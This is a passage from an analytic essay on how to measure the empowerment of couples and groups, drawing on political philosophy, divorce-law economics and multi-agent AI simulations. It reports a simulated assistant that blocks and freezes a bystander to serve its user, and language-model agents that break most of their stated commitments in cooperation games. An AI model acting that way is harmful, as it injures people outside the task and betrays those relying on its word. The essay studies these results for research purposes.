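Adding individual scores can count the same achievement more than once. If four people can each get the piano upstairs, the total includes four credits for moving one piano. As with the sickness fund, this does little harm if they seldom disagree about where the piano should go. It is a bigger problem for spouses who disagree about where to live, because only one of them can get their way. This kind of disagreement raised the number of joint projects needed from five to twenty when the partners were scored separately.

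Hindriks also thinks that only a group with some way of making decisions can be free or unfree, so ten strangers in a locked room are not a group in the relevant sense. This condition would help with the problem that two strangers have the same joint capacity as a husband and wife with the same actions. The couple would get a joint score because they can decide things together, and the strangers would not. The condition also fits common usage, since *Do group agents have free will?* (2025) notes that people often treat corporations, courts and states as agents over and above their members.

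A household can make decisions effectively when one person gives all the orders. Isaiah Berlin's warning about positive liberty, the idea that freedom means being in control of oneself, applies here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), he feared that people would identify a person's true self with a larger whole, such as a church or a state, and then coerce her in the name of her own freedom. The entry also mentions a permanent minority in a democracy, whose members are oppressed even though they belong to a self-governing society. A grandmother whom the rest of the household always outvotes is in much the same position.

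### Whose ability is it?

Development researchers have had a parallel argument about capabilities. A person's capabilities, in the approach that Amartya Sen began and Martha Nussbaum developed, are the things she is really able to do and be, such as staying healthy or taking part in politics. Peter Evans argued in 2002 that poor people usually gain capabilities by organising, through unions, village councils or women's groups, and he wrote of collective capabilities. Frances Stewart argued in 2005 that groups also shape what their members want and how they see themselves, for better or worse. Solava Ibrahim, writing about self-help groups in 2006, defined a collective capability as one that a person could not have had without joining in, and that benefits the group at large.

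Ingrid Robeyns and Sabina Alkire defend ethical individualism, the view that we should judge a group by what happens to each person in it. Robeyns holds this view even though groups may create most of what people can do, and she rejects the separate claim that individuals produce their own abilities. Her reasons are feminist, since economists who took the household as their unit often failed to notice that women in it were doing badly.

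Much of this disagreement disappears in the case of the sickness fund. Ibrahim would call the power to pay a hospital bill a collective capability, and Robeyns could call it an ability that each woman has because of the fund. Both would be describing the same 100. They would disagree if the fund did well and its members didn't, such as when the committee spends the money on a handsome meeting house and turns patients away. An ethical individualist has to say that this spending did no good unless somebody enjoys the building.

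Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group agents and moral status*, argue for the intermediate position that individuals have an interest in taking part in successful collective action. Playing in a string quartet would then benefit the violist in a way that hearing the same piece on the radio does not, and the benefit would be hers even though nobody could have it alone. A score for individuals can include this benefit only if the listed outcomes include taking part.

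Whether a joint ability is also each member's own depends on what we mean by "given the others' cooperation". Suppose a husband would move to the coast if his wife asked him to. Living there together is then one of her options, because whether it happens depends on what she does. Now suppose he will move only if he happens to feel like it, whatever she says. He may still cooperate, and they may end up living there, but she can't bring this about, so an empowerment calculation would rightly not count it toward her empowerment.

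Even an individual freedom may be fragile if it depends on other people. *Does collective unfreedom matter?* counts formation skating among one skater's individual freedoms, although he can't do it without the rest of the team. This seems right if the team meets every week and expects him, but less so if the others might drop him tomorrow. A republican theorist would ask whether he has any hold over them, such as a promise.

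### Agreements that nobody can cancel alone

Margaret Gilbert argues that when two people agree to walk together, they make a joint commitment that neither can rescind without the other, whereas someone who decides to walk alone can change their mind. If one of the two turns off without a word, the other is entitled to object and to demand that he come back. *The Freedom(s) within Collective Agency* (Vassilicos, 2020) sets out Raimo Tuomela's related view that people who act together as a group are committed to each other as well as to the goal, so the others can reproach a member who drops out more than they could if he had made a resolution only to himself.

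The walker can still go down the side road, but doing so breaks the joint commitment without cancelling it. The commitment alone therefore doesn't lower his empowerment, but it changes what he can do without wronging anybody. Either walker can end the walk alone, but only the two together can end it blamelessly. A list of where people end up walking would not include this joint power.

It also gives some support to counting a joint project as each member's own ability. Once a husband and wife have committed themselves to the farm, she is relying on more than his mood, because he owes her his part of the work. But he may still not do it, and her right to complain wouldn't get the crop harvested.

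Gilbert holds that even a coerced agreement creates obligations of this kind, although there may be overwhelming moral reasons to break it. A woman whose family pressed her into marriage could then be party to a joint commitment just as much as a woman who chose freely. So a joint commitment doesn't show that a group is good for its members, and an assistant that gave couples extra credit for being committed would give it to both marriages.

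Vassilicos finds a tension between cohesion and freedom in Tuomela's account. The more closely a project ties people together, the less room it leaves for any of them to act independently. A man who composts his household waste shares a goal with thousands of others, but it makes no difference to him if one of them stops. Members of the sickness fund are tied more closely, because a woman who leaves after paying in 10 and drawing 100 has taken 90 of other people's money. Groups that can do the most together may therefore be the ones that suffer most when a member leaves.

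### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation gets worse: they can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Easy exit can weaken voice. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most were the first to switch to the road, and once they had gone, the railway had less reason to improve.

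This might happen to the sickness fund. Suppose three of the ten women check the accounts, and then a bank opens in the next town. All ten now have one more place to put their money, so every option count goes up. But the three women who check the accounts move to the bank, nobody checks them any more, and the seven who stay end up with a fund that can't pay. A calculation that stopped on the day the bank opened would show only a gain, even though the new option left most of the members able to do less.

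Hirschman saw value in people being able to leave, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could go elsewhere. Loyalty helps by making that person try complaining first. He later concluded that exit and protest had strengthened each other in East Germany in 1989. Unlike a village, a couple cannot deteriorate after a dissatisfied member leaves, because it no longer exists. For couples, the more important part of his theory is that the possibility of leaving makes the other partner listen.

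Chandran Kukathas gives exit a much larger role. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) and earlier essays, he argues that a group has authority over its members only because they go along with it. The state shouldn't force a religious community to run itself on liberal lines, even if its rules are harsh, provided that its members are free to leave and have a wider society to go to. On his view, members who would lose a great deal by leaving face a hard decision but are still free to leave.

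Susan Moller Okin replied in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many of the groups that such theories protect, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young to men they didn't choose, and grow up expecting to obey. They then lack the money and qualifications to live elsewhere, and sometimes leaving doesn't even occur to them. A woman may also love the religion and the family that treat her badly, and Okin thought she shouldn't have to give them up to be treated as an equal. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), she had applied Hirschman's theory to marriage. The partner who would do better after a divorce has the stronger voice before it, so unequal chances of leaving affect a marriage even if the couple stays together.

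Kukathas can answer that a state powerful enough to guarantee everybody a realistic way to leave would have to supervise how every community brings up its daughters, and he trusts the state less than he trusts the communities. This is a serious argument about what governments should enforce, but it is a much weaker objection to a measure, which only has to describe what people can do. A woman who has a legal right to leave but no bus fare can't move away, so a count of her options that includes moving away is wrong.

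Counting combinations of options, as Carter does, helps with the women in between, who could leave but would lose something by doing so. Suppose a wife can stay or leave, keep or spend her savings, and keep or give up the house. If these choices are independent, she has eight combinations, or 3 bits. If she would lose both the savings and the house by leaving, she has four combinations in which she stays and one in which she leaves, or about 2.32 bits. Losing them if she leaves therefore reduces her freedom by about 0.68 bits. If we count only whether she stays or leaves, she has 1 bit in either case, so the measure misses this reduction.

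### Where a score could put the right to leave

The simplest treatment counts leaving as one option among many. Suppose the wife can bring about 8 outcomes within the marriage and leaving counts as a ninth. Taking it away reduces her empowerment by 0.17 bits, and one extra joint project would make up for the loss. If we look further ahead and count 8 other lives that leaving would open, she has 16 outcomes, and losing the exit lowers her empowerment by a full bit. Either way, enough extra joint projects would offset trapping her in the marriage.

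This treatment also tends to help the wrong person. Suppose each partner has 8 certain outcomes inside the marriage and 8 more outside it, but her chance of managing to leave is 20% and his is 80%. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power squares these chances when ζ = 2, so her sum is 8 + 8 × 0.04 = 8.32 and his is 13.12. If an assistant can raise only one partner's chance by ten percentage points, helping her would add about 0.07 bits to her power, while helping him would add about 0.14 to his. Even their rule for combining members' scores, which favours the weaker person, would have the assistant help him if ξ = 1, though it would help her if ξ = 2. Squaring was meant to give less credit for unreliable control, but it also makes raising a low chance of leaving count for less than raising a high one by the same amount, which is close to the reverse of what Okin would want.

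Treating exit as a constraint avoids trading it against the group's score, because the assistant may raise that score however it likes as long as it doesn't reduce anyone's chance of leaving. This protects the wife's current chance of leaving, but the assistant could let it stay at 20% indefinitely. A minimum of, say, 50% would require the assistant to improve her chance first. Hirschman's argument and the sickness fund both suggest that the constraint shouldn't require leaving to be free. It seems fair to ask a departing member to repay the 90 she owes, but not to charge her 500 to discourage others from leaving. The two charges may be hard to tell apart when the debt is years of unpaid work on a farm.

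Checking people one at a time has a further problem. Suppose a farm has ten partners and enough cash to buy out one of them. Each can leave with her share if the others stay, so the farm passes all ten checks, but if two want to go, one will have to stay or leave with nothing. Cohen's room example has the same structure. The test should count how many members could leave together, at least where they are likely to want to leave for the same reason.

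The strictest treatment counts a group only if its members can leave, which is closest to Kukathas's idea that a group's authority depends on its members' willingness to stay. Suppose a couple score 4 bits and 1 bit alone and 6 together. If the wife couldn't leave, their surplus of 1 bit wouldn't count, and the score would fall to 5. An assistant could then gain nothing from a joint project that worked only because she was stuck. It could still gain from the husband's own score, so the condition wouldn't fully protect her. The result would also depend heavily on the threshold for being able to leave, because a tiny change in her chances of leaving could add or remove the whole surplus.

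Neither a baby nor a man with advanced dementia can leave a family under any threshold. If every member had to be able to leave, no household containing either of them would count as a group, although families do the most for these people. We could apply the condition only to adults who are able to decide for themselves. The baby would then need protection based on the power she can expect to have when she grows up, including the power to leave, because her own score can't protect her while she has no power to lose.

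## Experiments with simulated agents

The worked examples of marriage had to assume how reliable each spouse would be. A simulation can replace some of those assumptions, because researchers give the agents a score to maximise and then observe what they do to one another. Several experiments measure empowerment among agents that can't make promises, while others let agents bind themselves but measure points instead of empowerment. Both kinds are relevant to parts of the defence of marriage, but no experiment has yet tested it by comparing a pair's joint capacity with and without a commitment.

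### Two pendulums and a tendon

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah and colleagues simulate two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent can apply force only at its own hinge, and its empowerment measures how much it can affect its own pendulum's angle over the next 1.3 seconds. An agent has high empowerment when its pendulum is upright, because a small push can then send the pendulum down on either side.

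If one agent is much stronger than the other, it tends to swing itself upright and stay there, while the tendon holds the weaker one back. If they are about equally strong, both can stand upright at once. Each then has high empowerment, but usually less than an agent that dominates its partner, so an agent may have more empowerment with a weaker partner than with an equal.

In another version, the right-hand agent maximises the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum then gets upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it would have failed if each agent had maximised its own empowerment. The stronger the right-hand agent is, the weaker the left-hand agent can be and still get upright.

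The result shows that one agent's help can open up states that another couldn't reach alone. Unlike a devoted spouse, though, the helper never committed itself to anything, because the researchers gave it its objective and it could not change it. Each agent also chooses its next action on the assumption that the other will do nothing. A promise would therefore not affect its choice, so this design can't show what assurance is worth. It does show that two equals sometimes end up cooperating without any assurance.

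### A flock that splits in two

Shah and colleagues also simulate a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. Each agent can also steer, and its empowerment is its control over its own heading. When the agents don't steer, they soon all head in one direction, and their average empowerment falls steadily as they align. When each agent steers to maximise its own empowerment, the average stays much higher and the flock never aligns. It settles into a single band of two streams moving in opposite directions.

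The falling average is consistent with the complaint that belonging to a group reduces people's options. The researchers also tried a flock of 100 in which every agent but one acted to increase a single leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose. The other 99 lined up with each other and the leader went the opposite way, so they gave up their freedom of direction to let one agent differ from them. A family does something similar when it arranges everything around the father's career.

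However, agents that try to keep their futures open don't always scatter. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with an earlier one by Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in which each agent tried to keep open as many different future views of its neighbours as possible. Those agents drew together, lined up and avoided collisions without any instruction to do so. The two experiments differ in several ways, but Shah and colleagues think that what the agents observe matters. Whether a tie reduces someone's options depends on which outcomes we count, as with the parent who teaches a daughter the violin.

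### The score nobody computed

Shah and colleagues score every agent separately and never compute the joint capacity of the pair or the flock. Their separate scores do set a minimum for it. If A₁ to Aₙ are the agents' actions, S′₁ to S′ₙ are their own later headings, and S′ is all the headings together, then

I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′) ≥ I(A₁; S′₁) + … + I(Aₙ; S′ₙ)

as long as the agents act independently. To see why, suppose we learn the agents' actions one at a time. Each action that we already know stops being noise, so the next one tells us at least as much about the outcome as it would have told us by itself.

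When the flock lines up, the right-hand side of the inequality falls, but the left-hand side doesn't have to. The inequality therefore allows the members' scores to drop while the group becomes able to do more.

Suppose two people each push a cart over rough ground, then give up one cart and push the other together. Pushing in step doubles the push and makes the signal four times as strong, because signal strength is proportional to the square of the push. The table gives the results in bits for weak and strong people, calculated with the bell-curve formula from the interference model and a noise of 1 for the bumps.

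| Signal strength of each person | Own score, separate carts | Own score, shared cart | Joint capacity, separate carts | Joint capacity, shared cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 1.85 |

In both rows, sharing a cart lowers each person's own score. It raises the pair's joint capacity only if they are weak compared with the bumps, and the two arrangements give equal joint capacity at a strength of 2. Strong people already control their own carts well, so they gain more from having a second cart than from pushing one together. The weak pair benefits from sharing only if they coordinate their pushes, since pushing independently would give them only 0.79 bits, less than they had with separate carts.

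We can't use this toy model to determine which row a real couple is in. But anyone who saw only the two columns of individual scores would conclude that sharing was a loss in both cases.

### An assistant, a user and a bystander

In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (since revised and renamed *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) put two simulated people and an assistant in a grid of squares. The assistant learns to empower one person, the user, and ignores the other, the bystander. Each person earns a reward for reaching a target square. The rewards are independent, and two people with the same target can stand on it together, so they aren't competing.

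In one layout, the assistant pushes a box aside and leaves it blocking a hallway, with the bystander stuck behind it. Stepping out of the way would have helped the user just as much. The assistant's objective doesn't penalize blocking the hallway, so the assistant never pulls the box back. In another layout, the assistant can freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it does this more often as training goes on.

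For the revised paper, Yang and colleagues tested 400 layouts. Bystanders lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of them, depending on what the assistant could do and which measure of the user's options it maximised. These percentages are a poor guide to how often an assistant would harm bystanders in a real house, because the random layout generator starts the user where boxes can trap her, and most of the harm comes from narrow passages that the assistant can block. Still, a house has many things that only one person can use at a time, such as the car.

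Yang and colleagues tested 110 variations of one layout, with the targets and the keys needed to reach them in different places. An assistant that served only the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. (In the other four, the target was in the hallway itself.) The obvious remedy is to have the assistant serve both people, so they then trained one to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. The bystander now gained empowerment in 52% of the 106 affected layouts, and in the rest the assistant had no significant effect on it. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's reward was lower than with an assistant that served only her.

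Whether that is a good outcome depends on whose assistant it is. The revised paper suggests that an assistant which accepts a lower reward for its user may be better aligned with the wider society, but does not settle the question. A married couple's assistant would presumably have two users, so a fall in one person's reward would be partly a matter of fairness between them.

Yang and colleagues' "joint empowerment" is the two people's summed empowerment with equal weights, so it doesn't treat them as a unit. The two also wouldn't gain much by acting as a unit, because each reward depends on one person reaching a target and no task requires both. They can help each other mainly by staying out of each other's way, as on Capdepuy and colleagues' line of tiles.

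This estimate of empowerment would also miss the value of a promise. To score a person, the computer tries each possible first step, moves everyone at random for the rest of the simulation, and measures how much the person's final position depends on that first step. Suppose the bystander promised to stay out of the hallway until the user had passed. The calculation would still let the bystander wander into it, so the user's score would be the same with or without the promise. An assistant trained on this score would not be rewarded for helping two people reach an agreement, even one that would benefit both.

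The simulated people couldn't have made a commitment to each other, because they follow fixed rules for finding the shortest path to their targets and neither learns anything about the other. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about whether a commitment would raise their score. It does give good evidence that serving one person can harm another, and some evidence that adding up scores reduces the harm.

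### Teams that count as one agent

Yang and colleagues credit the summed objective to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. That paper also uses the name "joint empowerment", but its definition is different. It measures the capacity from all the agents' actions together to the next state of the world, as if the team were "a single organism". This is much closer to joint capacity. (It describes the team's behaviour as a list of separate policies, so if the agents choose independently it is really uncoordinated capacity, and in practice the training used an estimated lower bound.)

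Agents that learn together often come to rely on each other's habits, and then fail when a partner changes. To prevent this, Van der Heiden and colleagues added a bonus for joint empowerment, which they thought would keep the agents responsive to each other. In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. With a standard training method, the collision rate was 53.3% and the team succeeded 80.5% of the time. With the bonus, the collision rate fell to 13.3% and the success rate rose to 95.9%. In a driving simulator with three cars, the collision rate at junctions fell from 12.7% to 5.6%.

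These are large improvements, and they show that scoring a team as one agent can be practical. The explanation is again mostly about space. Agents about to collide have little room to manoeuvre, so their joint empowerment is low, and they learn from the bonus to keep apart or give way. The agents also share a single task reward, so none can gain by letting the others down, and the team doesn't need the assurance that a marriage might provide. The paper reports rewards, collisions and successes rather than empowerment, so we can't tell how many bits the team gained.

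The same group later tested a bonus based on transfer empowerment in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022). Transfer empowerment is the capacity from one agent's action to another agent's next action, or how much one agent could influence what the other decides. A speaker knew which landmark was the target, and a listener had to get there by following the speaker's signals. In an easy task, the bonus increased the listener's average distance from the target from 0.22 to 0.41. In the hardest task, with obstacles and landmarks that the listener couldn't see, it reduced the distance from 0.52 to 0.44 and the rate of hitting obstacles from about 60% to 27%. The learning curves average only three training runs, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

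Transfer empowerment measures how responsive one person is to another, which is part of what people want from a spouse. A wife whose husband comes home early when she asks has some transfer empowerment. But a promise often works by making a person less responsive. If he has promised to be home by six whatever anyone says, her requests no longer affect when he arrives, so her transfer empowerment over that decision is zero, even though she can still plan dinner around his arrival. A bonus for transfer empowerment would discourage that promise. It would also be largest for a husband who obeys every instruction, provided different instructions lead him to do different things.

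A more recent measure comes closer to measuring assurance. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores an agent's action by how much more certain it makes its teammates' next decisions. A reliable promise could score well because the other person then knows which plan to choose. But a threat could also score well, because someone left with only one option is very certain about what to do next.

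*Learning to Choose* (2026) defines "system empowerment" for a team of AI agents that work in sequence. One part of the system picks a method for solving a problem, others write and run the code, and the score measures how strongly the choice of method determines the result. If an agent misreads or ignores its instructions, the score drops. With eight methods and perfect communication, the score could be 3 bits, and it would be zero if the code always used the same method no matter which one was picked.

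Here the team does have its own score, but only the first member makes a choice, and the others pass it along. A household where one person decides and everyone else complies would score very well. That may be what we want from a chain of software agents, but for a family, this measure has the same fault as joint capacity in that it doesn't show who is deciding.

### Agents that can bind themselves

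The experiments on commitments between agents don't measure empowerment, but some of them test whether agents keep promises that nothing enforces. *When Agents Lie* (2026) records how often language models break their stated commitments in ten-round games where every player runs the same model. In a public goods game, in which everyone benefits if all contribute, agents running a GPT model broke 97% of their commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. In the diner's dilemma, where friends split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order an expensive dish, the same model broke about 97% on average and never improved much. A Llama model broke 98% of its commitments in the diner's dilemma, but only 10% in a game about overusing a shared resource.

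In the worked examples, each couple's chance of success was the same for every joint project. These results suggest that reliability depends on the project as well as the partner, at least for language models. Someone who can be trusted with the savings may be unreliable about the dishes, so using one number for both would be misleading.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) compares agreements with and without enforcement. Agents learn how much effort to put into limiting climate change, and pairs of them can agree on a level. In the non-binding version, the agreement neither restricts what they do nor changes their payoffs. The isolation paradox arises again, since an agent gains by cutting its effort while the others keep theirs up, and the others lose. In the binding version, agents incur a penalty if they do less than they agreed to.

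*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, testing six language models in four games where each player does better by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Every model always acted selfishly when the games were played once with nothing added. The researchers then tried four ways to encourage cooperation: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players a new partner's record, letting players hand their decision to a trusted mediator, and letting them sign contracts that move payments between them. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition worked much less well when the players' partners varied, which is some reason for caution about assuming that people will come to cooperate simply by staying together long enough.

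The contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment don't take away any actions, so they resemble a marriage that people can leave if they accept a penalty. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose they sign a contract that requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 points. Each player then gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both do better by cooperating.

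The contract doubles each player's expected payoff but leaves their joint capacity at 2 bits, because both can still defect and the same four combinations of actions are possible. An assistant that maximised joint capacity would therefore be indifferent to the most effective kind of agreement in the experiment. Goal-attainment power would go up, because a player who wants both of them to cooperate can now count on it.

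*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that is closer to the hold-up problem. Two language models each try to cross a board of red and blue squares from a green starting square to a green goal. To enter a red or blue square, a player must spend a chip of that colour, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. In one version, players can promise to supply the chips for each other's later moves, and nothing stops them from breaking the promise.

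The contracts remove that choice. The players negotiate before anyone moves, and if they agree, the computer transfers the chips automatically. A player who has run out of the promised chips scores zero. Other contracts let players share their final points, or keep the agreement in ordinary language and use another model to determine whether it covers a given move. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading did.

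The models also did poorly when one player could reach the goal alone and the other couldn't. On such a board, the stronger player can get 70 points without help, while the weaker player gets nothing without at least one chip from the stronger. If the weaker player trades two chips for one and both then take the shortest route, the stronger finishes with 75 points and the weaker with 65. If the weaker player needs only that one chip, the stronger could hold out for ten in return. The stronger would then finish with 115 points and the weaker with 25, which is still better for the weaker player than not trading.

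Both deals give the pair the maximum total of 140, and both pass one of the paper's tests because each player gets more than they could have got alone. Wyse and colleagues measure inequality separately. A binding contract would enforce either deal equally well. It would protect the weaker player from a broken promise, but it wouldn't improve her bargaining position. Okin's argument about unequal chances of leaving a marriage relies on the same distinction.

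It is doubtful how much of this applies to people. In this game, each model plays against a copy of itself for only a few turns. The contracts mostly cover moves the players can list in advance, whereas spouses can't foresee much of what they will need from each other. The games also leave out children, illness and changes in what people want. The experiments are better evidence about the mechanism, which is that enforcement can make joint projects possible among agents who would otherwise let each other down.

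A closer test would give two agents some projects that need both of them, then run the same world with exit free, penalized or forbidden. The researchers could then compute the pair's joint capacity and goal-attainment power, along with each agent's own score and chance of leaving. They could also measure how reliable a given penalty makes the agents, which the worked examples had to assume. But they would still have to decide how many joint projects to include, and the ranking may depend on that number. Only evidence about people can show how many joint projects real couples have and whether they take on fewer when a partner can easily leave.

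## Studies of couples and families: divorce law and moving for work

Researchers cannot run an experiment that lets some couples divorce and not others, but American states came close in the 1970s by making divorce easier for all their married couples at once. Until then, in most states, a spouse who wanted a divorce needed either the other's consent or proof of wrongdoing, such as adultery or violence. Unilateral divorce lets either spouse end the marriage without the other's agreement. Stevenson (2006), in *The Impact of Divorce Laws on Marriage-Specific Capital*, counts 29 states that introduced unrestricted unilateral divorce between 1967 and 1978.

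The reform is a useful test because it came from outside the couple. We would learn little from comparing couples who could part easily with couples who couldn't, since people who keep separate bank accounts may already doubt each other. A new state law makes leaving easier for devoted and doubtful couples alike. Researchers can then compare changes in behaviour in the states that reformed with changes over the same years in the states that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups of states would have changed in the same way without the reform. A history by Herbert Jacob, which Stevenson cites, gives that assumption some support. Legal experts presented the reforms as routine tidying-up and the press hardly reported them, so they were probably not a response to a local crisis in marriage.

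Stevenson and Wolfers explain in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* that under the old law an unhappy wife could walk out, but she could take none of the couple's property and could not remarry. The reform therefore made leaving easier. The researchers who studied it recorded whether couples studied, worked, saved and had children, and whether they were safe. They did not compute empowerment or count anyone's options.

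### Bargaining when either can leave

Suppose a couple has 100 a week to live on, of which the husband gets 70 and the wife 30. If they divorced, she would have 40 and he would have 50. When a divorce needs his consent, she can't threaten to leave for the 40, because he can refuse. Once she can divorce him without his consent, he has to offer her at least 40 to keep her. He will do so, since that leaves him with 60, which is more than he would have alone. They stay married, so the divorce rate doesn't show that her share has risen.

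The 40 is her outside option, meaning what she would have if she left. The same law can hurt a wife who relied on a promise. Suppose the couple agreed to share the 100 equally, and she gave up her job to look after their children, so that a divorce would leave him with 60 and her with 30. He can now insist on 60, and she is better off accepting the remaining 40 than leaving with 30. Economists call this limited commitment. Spouses can plan together, but they can rely only on plans that leave each of them at least as well off as a divorce would. If she foresees this, she may keep her job, which is the hold-up problem again.

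Some theories of the household don't predict these effects. Gary Becker argued that spouses who can bargain freely will stay together whenever the marriage is worth more to the two of them than a divorce, whatever the law. In the example, the marriage is worth 100 and a divorce 90, so they stay together under either law, and only the division changes. In other theories even the division stays the same, either because the spouses want the same things or because they threaten to be uncooperative at home rather than to leave. If spouses who stay married behave differently after a reform, the possibility of leaving probably matters to them.

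Stevenson and Wolfers cite a separate finding by Wolfers that the reforms raised the divorce rate only slightly and that the rise faded within a decade, which is a reason to look mainly at people who stay married.

### What newlyweds put into a marriage

To find out what commitment makes possible, Stevenson studied couples in the first two years of a first marriage, using 329,952 observations from the 1970 and 1980 censuses. She left out couples who had been married longer because they had made many of their decisions under the old law, and the worst of their marriages might already have ended. The table gives her estimates, adjusted for the spouses' backgrounds and the state's property rules.

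| What newlyweds did | Average share | Change under unilateral divorce |
|---|---|---|
| One spouse worked while the other studied | 10% | Down 0.9 percentage points |
| Both worked full time | 25% | Up 2.0 points |
| The wife had a job | 52% | Up 2.4 points |
| They had a child | 31% | Down 2.4 points |
| They owned their home | 31% | No clear change |

The first row comes closest to the bookkeeping example of the hold-up problem. A wife who pays the bills while her husband trains as a doctor is repaid later from his salary, provided they stay together. When husbands could divorce without their wives' consent, fewer couples took this risk. Children are another investment that parents enjoy more fully together, because after a divorce one parent usually sees less of the child.

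These results support the claim that people attempt fewer joint projects when a partner can easily leave, but the effects are modest. The share of newlyweds supporting a student fell by about a tenth, so most couples who would have done this under the old law presumably still did under the new one. In the worked example, commitment raised a project's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.95, and the table gives no evidence that divorce law makes a difference that large. But Stevenson compared a stricter form of marriage with a looser one, so her figures don't measure how much marriage adds for people who would otherwise have no commitment. Some couples may also have only postponed having children or studying.

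She also cannot fully separate changes in what couples did from changes in who married. Easier divorce may encourage people to marry despite doubts about the match, or it may make them choosier. She found more newlyweds who had conceived a child before the wedding, which suggests that some couples were trying out marriage because they could leave it. A more recent study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of Divorce Laws on the Equilibrium in the Marriage Market* (2024), finds that unilateral divorce led people to marry partners more like themselves. In the study's model, this happens largely because couples cooperate less and share less risk. The worked examples kept the same two people on both sides of the comparison, but a change in the law may change who marries whom.

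How these changes would affect a couple's score depends on the measure. Suppose the couple could still put the husband through medical school but decide against it. Their joint capacity hasn't changed, but their goal-attainment power has fallen if the plan is now less likely to work out for both of them. The wife's own score may have gone up, because the job she kept would support her if she left. The second and third rows of the table could therefore mean that couples lost something together, that wives gained something separately, or both.

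### Savings, work and the division of property

Voena (2013), in *Yours, Mine and Ours*, studied couples who had married before the reforms, so that the new laws could not have influenced their choice of partner. She followed them through two long-running American surveys, with 3,858 women in the data on work and 4,538 couples in the data on savings. She also separated the states by what happens to property in a divorce. In title states, each spouse kept whatever was in his or her own name. In community property states, the two split what they had acquired during the marriage equally. (In a third group, a judge decided what was fair.)

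After community property states introduced unilateral divorce, couples' assets rose by about $12,000 in 1990 dollars, roughly a sixth of the average holding. Wives' employment rate, which averaged 54%, fell by 5.8 percentage points. In title states, neither assets nor wives' employment clearly changed.

Voena's explanation resembles the case of the wife who went from 30 to 40. A woman who has a small share of the couple's resources during the marriage, but would get half the property in a divorce, gains a strong outside option once she can divorce without her husband's consent. According to Voena's model, wives' wishes had counted for only a third as much as their husbands' before the reforms. Voena takes the fall in wives' employment as a sign that they were getting a better deal, and time-use surveys suggest they gained leisure and did hardly any extra housework.

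This evidence is indirect because the surveys didn't record how spouses divided what they consumed. Employment dropped at once and later recovered, while savings began to rise only after about six years.

The higher savings do not necessarily mean that couples were better off, either. In the model, equal division works like a tax on saving for the spouse who has been getting more than half, because part of what he saves will go to his wife if they divorce. Cautious couples respond by saving more. Equal division can even work against the spouse it is meant to help. If a wife already enjoys half of everything but earns less than her husband, she might need more than half of the savings to maintain the same standard of living after a divorce, and equal division prevents the couple from setting that much aside for her.

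The wives in Voena's study worked less after the reform, while the newlywed wives in Stevenson's worked more, including in community property states, where their employment rose by 3.2 percentage points. A newlywed can still decide how far to depend on her husband, but a woman who has been married for ten years has probably decided already, and the new law improves her terms.

That would reconcile the results, but Stevenson (2007), in *Divorce-Law Changes, Household Bargaining, and Married Women's Labor Supply Revisited*, found that unilateral divorce increased work among both married and unmarried women, whatever the property law. She also reports that earlier findings that the effect depended on property law do not hold up when the method changes. The evidence on wives' employment is unsettled, and it would be hard to interpret even if it were settled. A wife may take a job because she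 wants one or because she is afraid of being left, and the job gives her more options in either case.

### A house as security

If the law won't hold spouses to their promises, they may look for another way to secure them. Lafortune and Low (2023), in *Collateralized Marriage*, argue that a jointly owned house can serve as collateral, property a borrower stands to lose if he doesn't repay. A wife who spends years at home with children gives up future earnings, and after a divorce she would live largely on her own earnings. But American courts treat a house bought during the marriage as joint property, even if the husband made every mortgage payment, and the parent who has the children often gets the use of it. He might hide or spend other savings, but he can't hide a house. The house therefore gives her some financial security if they divorce and gives him less reason to leave.

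Couples who own homes differ from couples who rent in many other ways, so Lafortune and Low needed a reason for owning that had nothing to do with the marriage. They used house prices in people's state of birth in the year they turned 25, the most common age to marry, because higher prices mean a larger down payment. Their data come from a large American survey between 2008 and 2014. People who faced prices at 25 that were higher by about as much as California's rose between 2011 and 2016 were about 4 percentage points less likely to own a home when surveyed, against an average of 68%.

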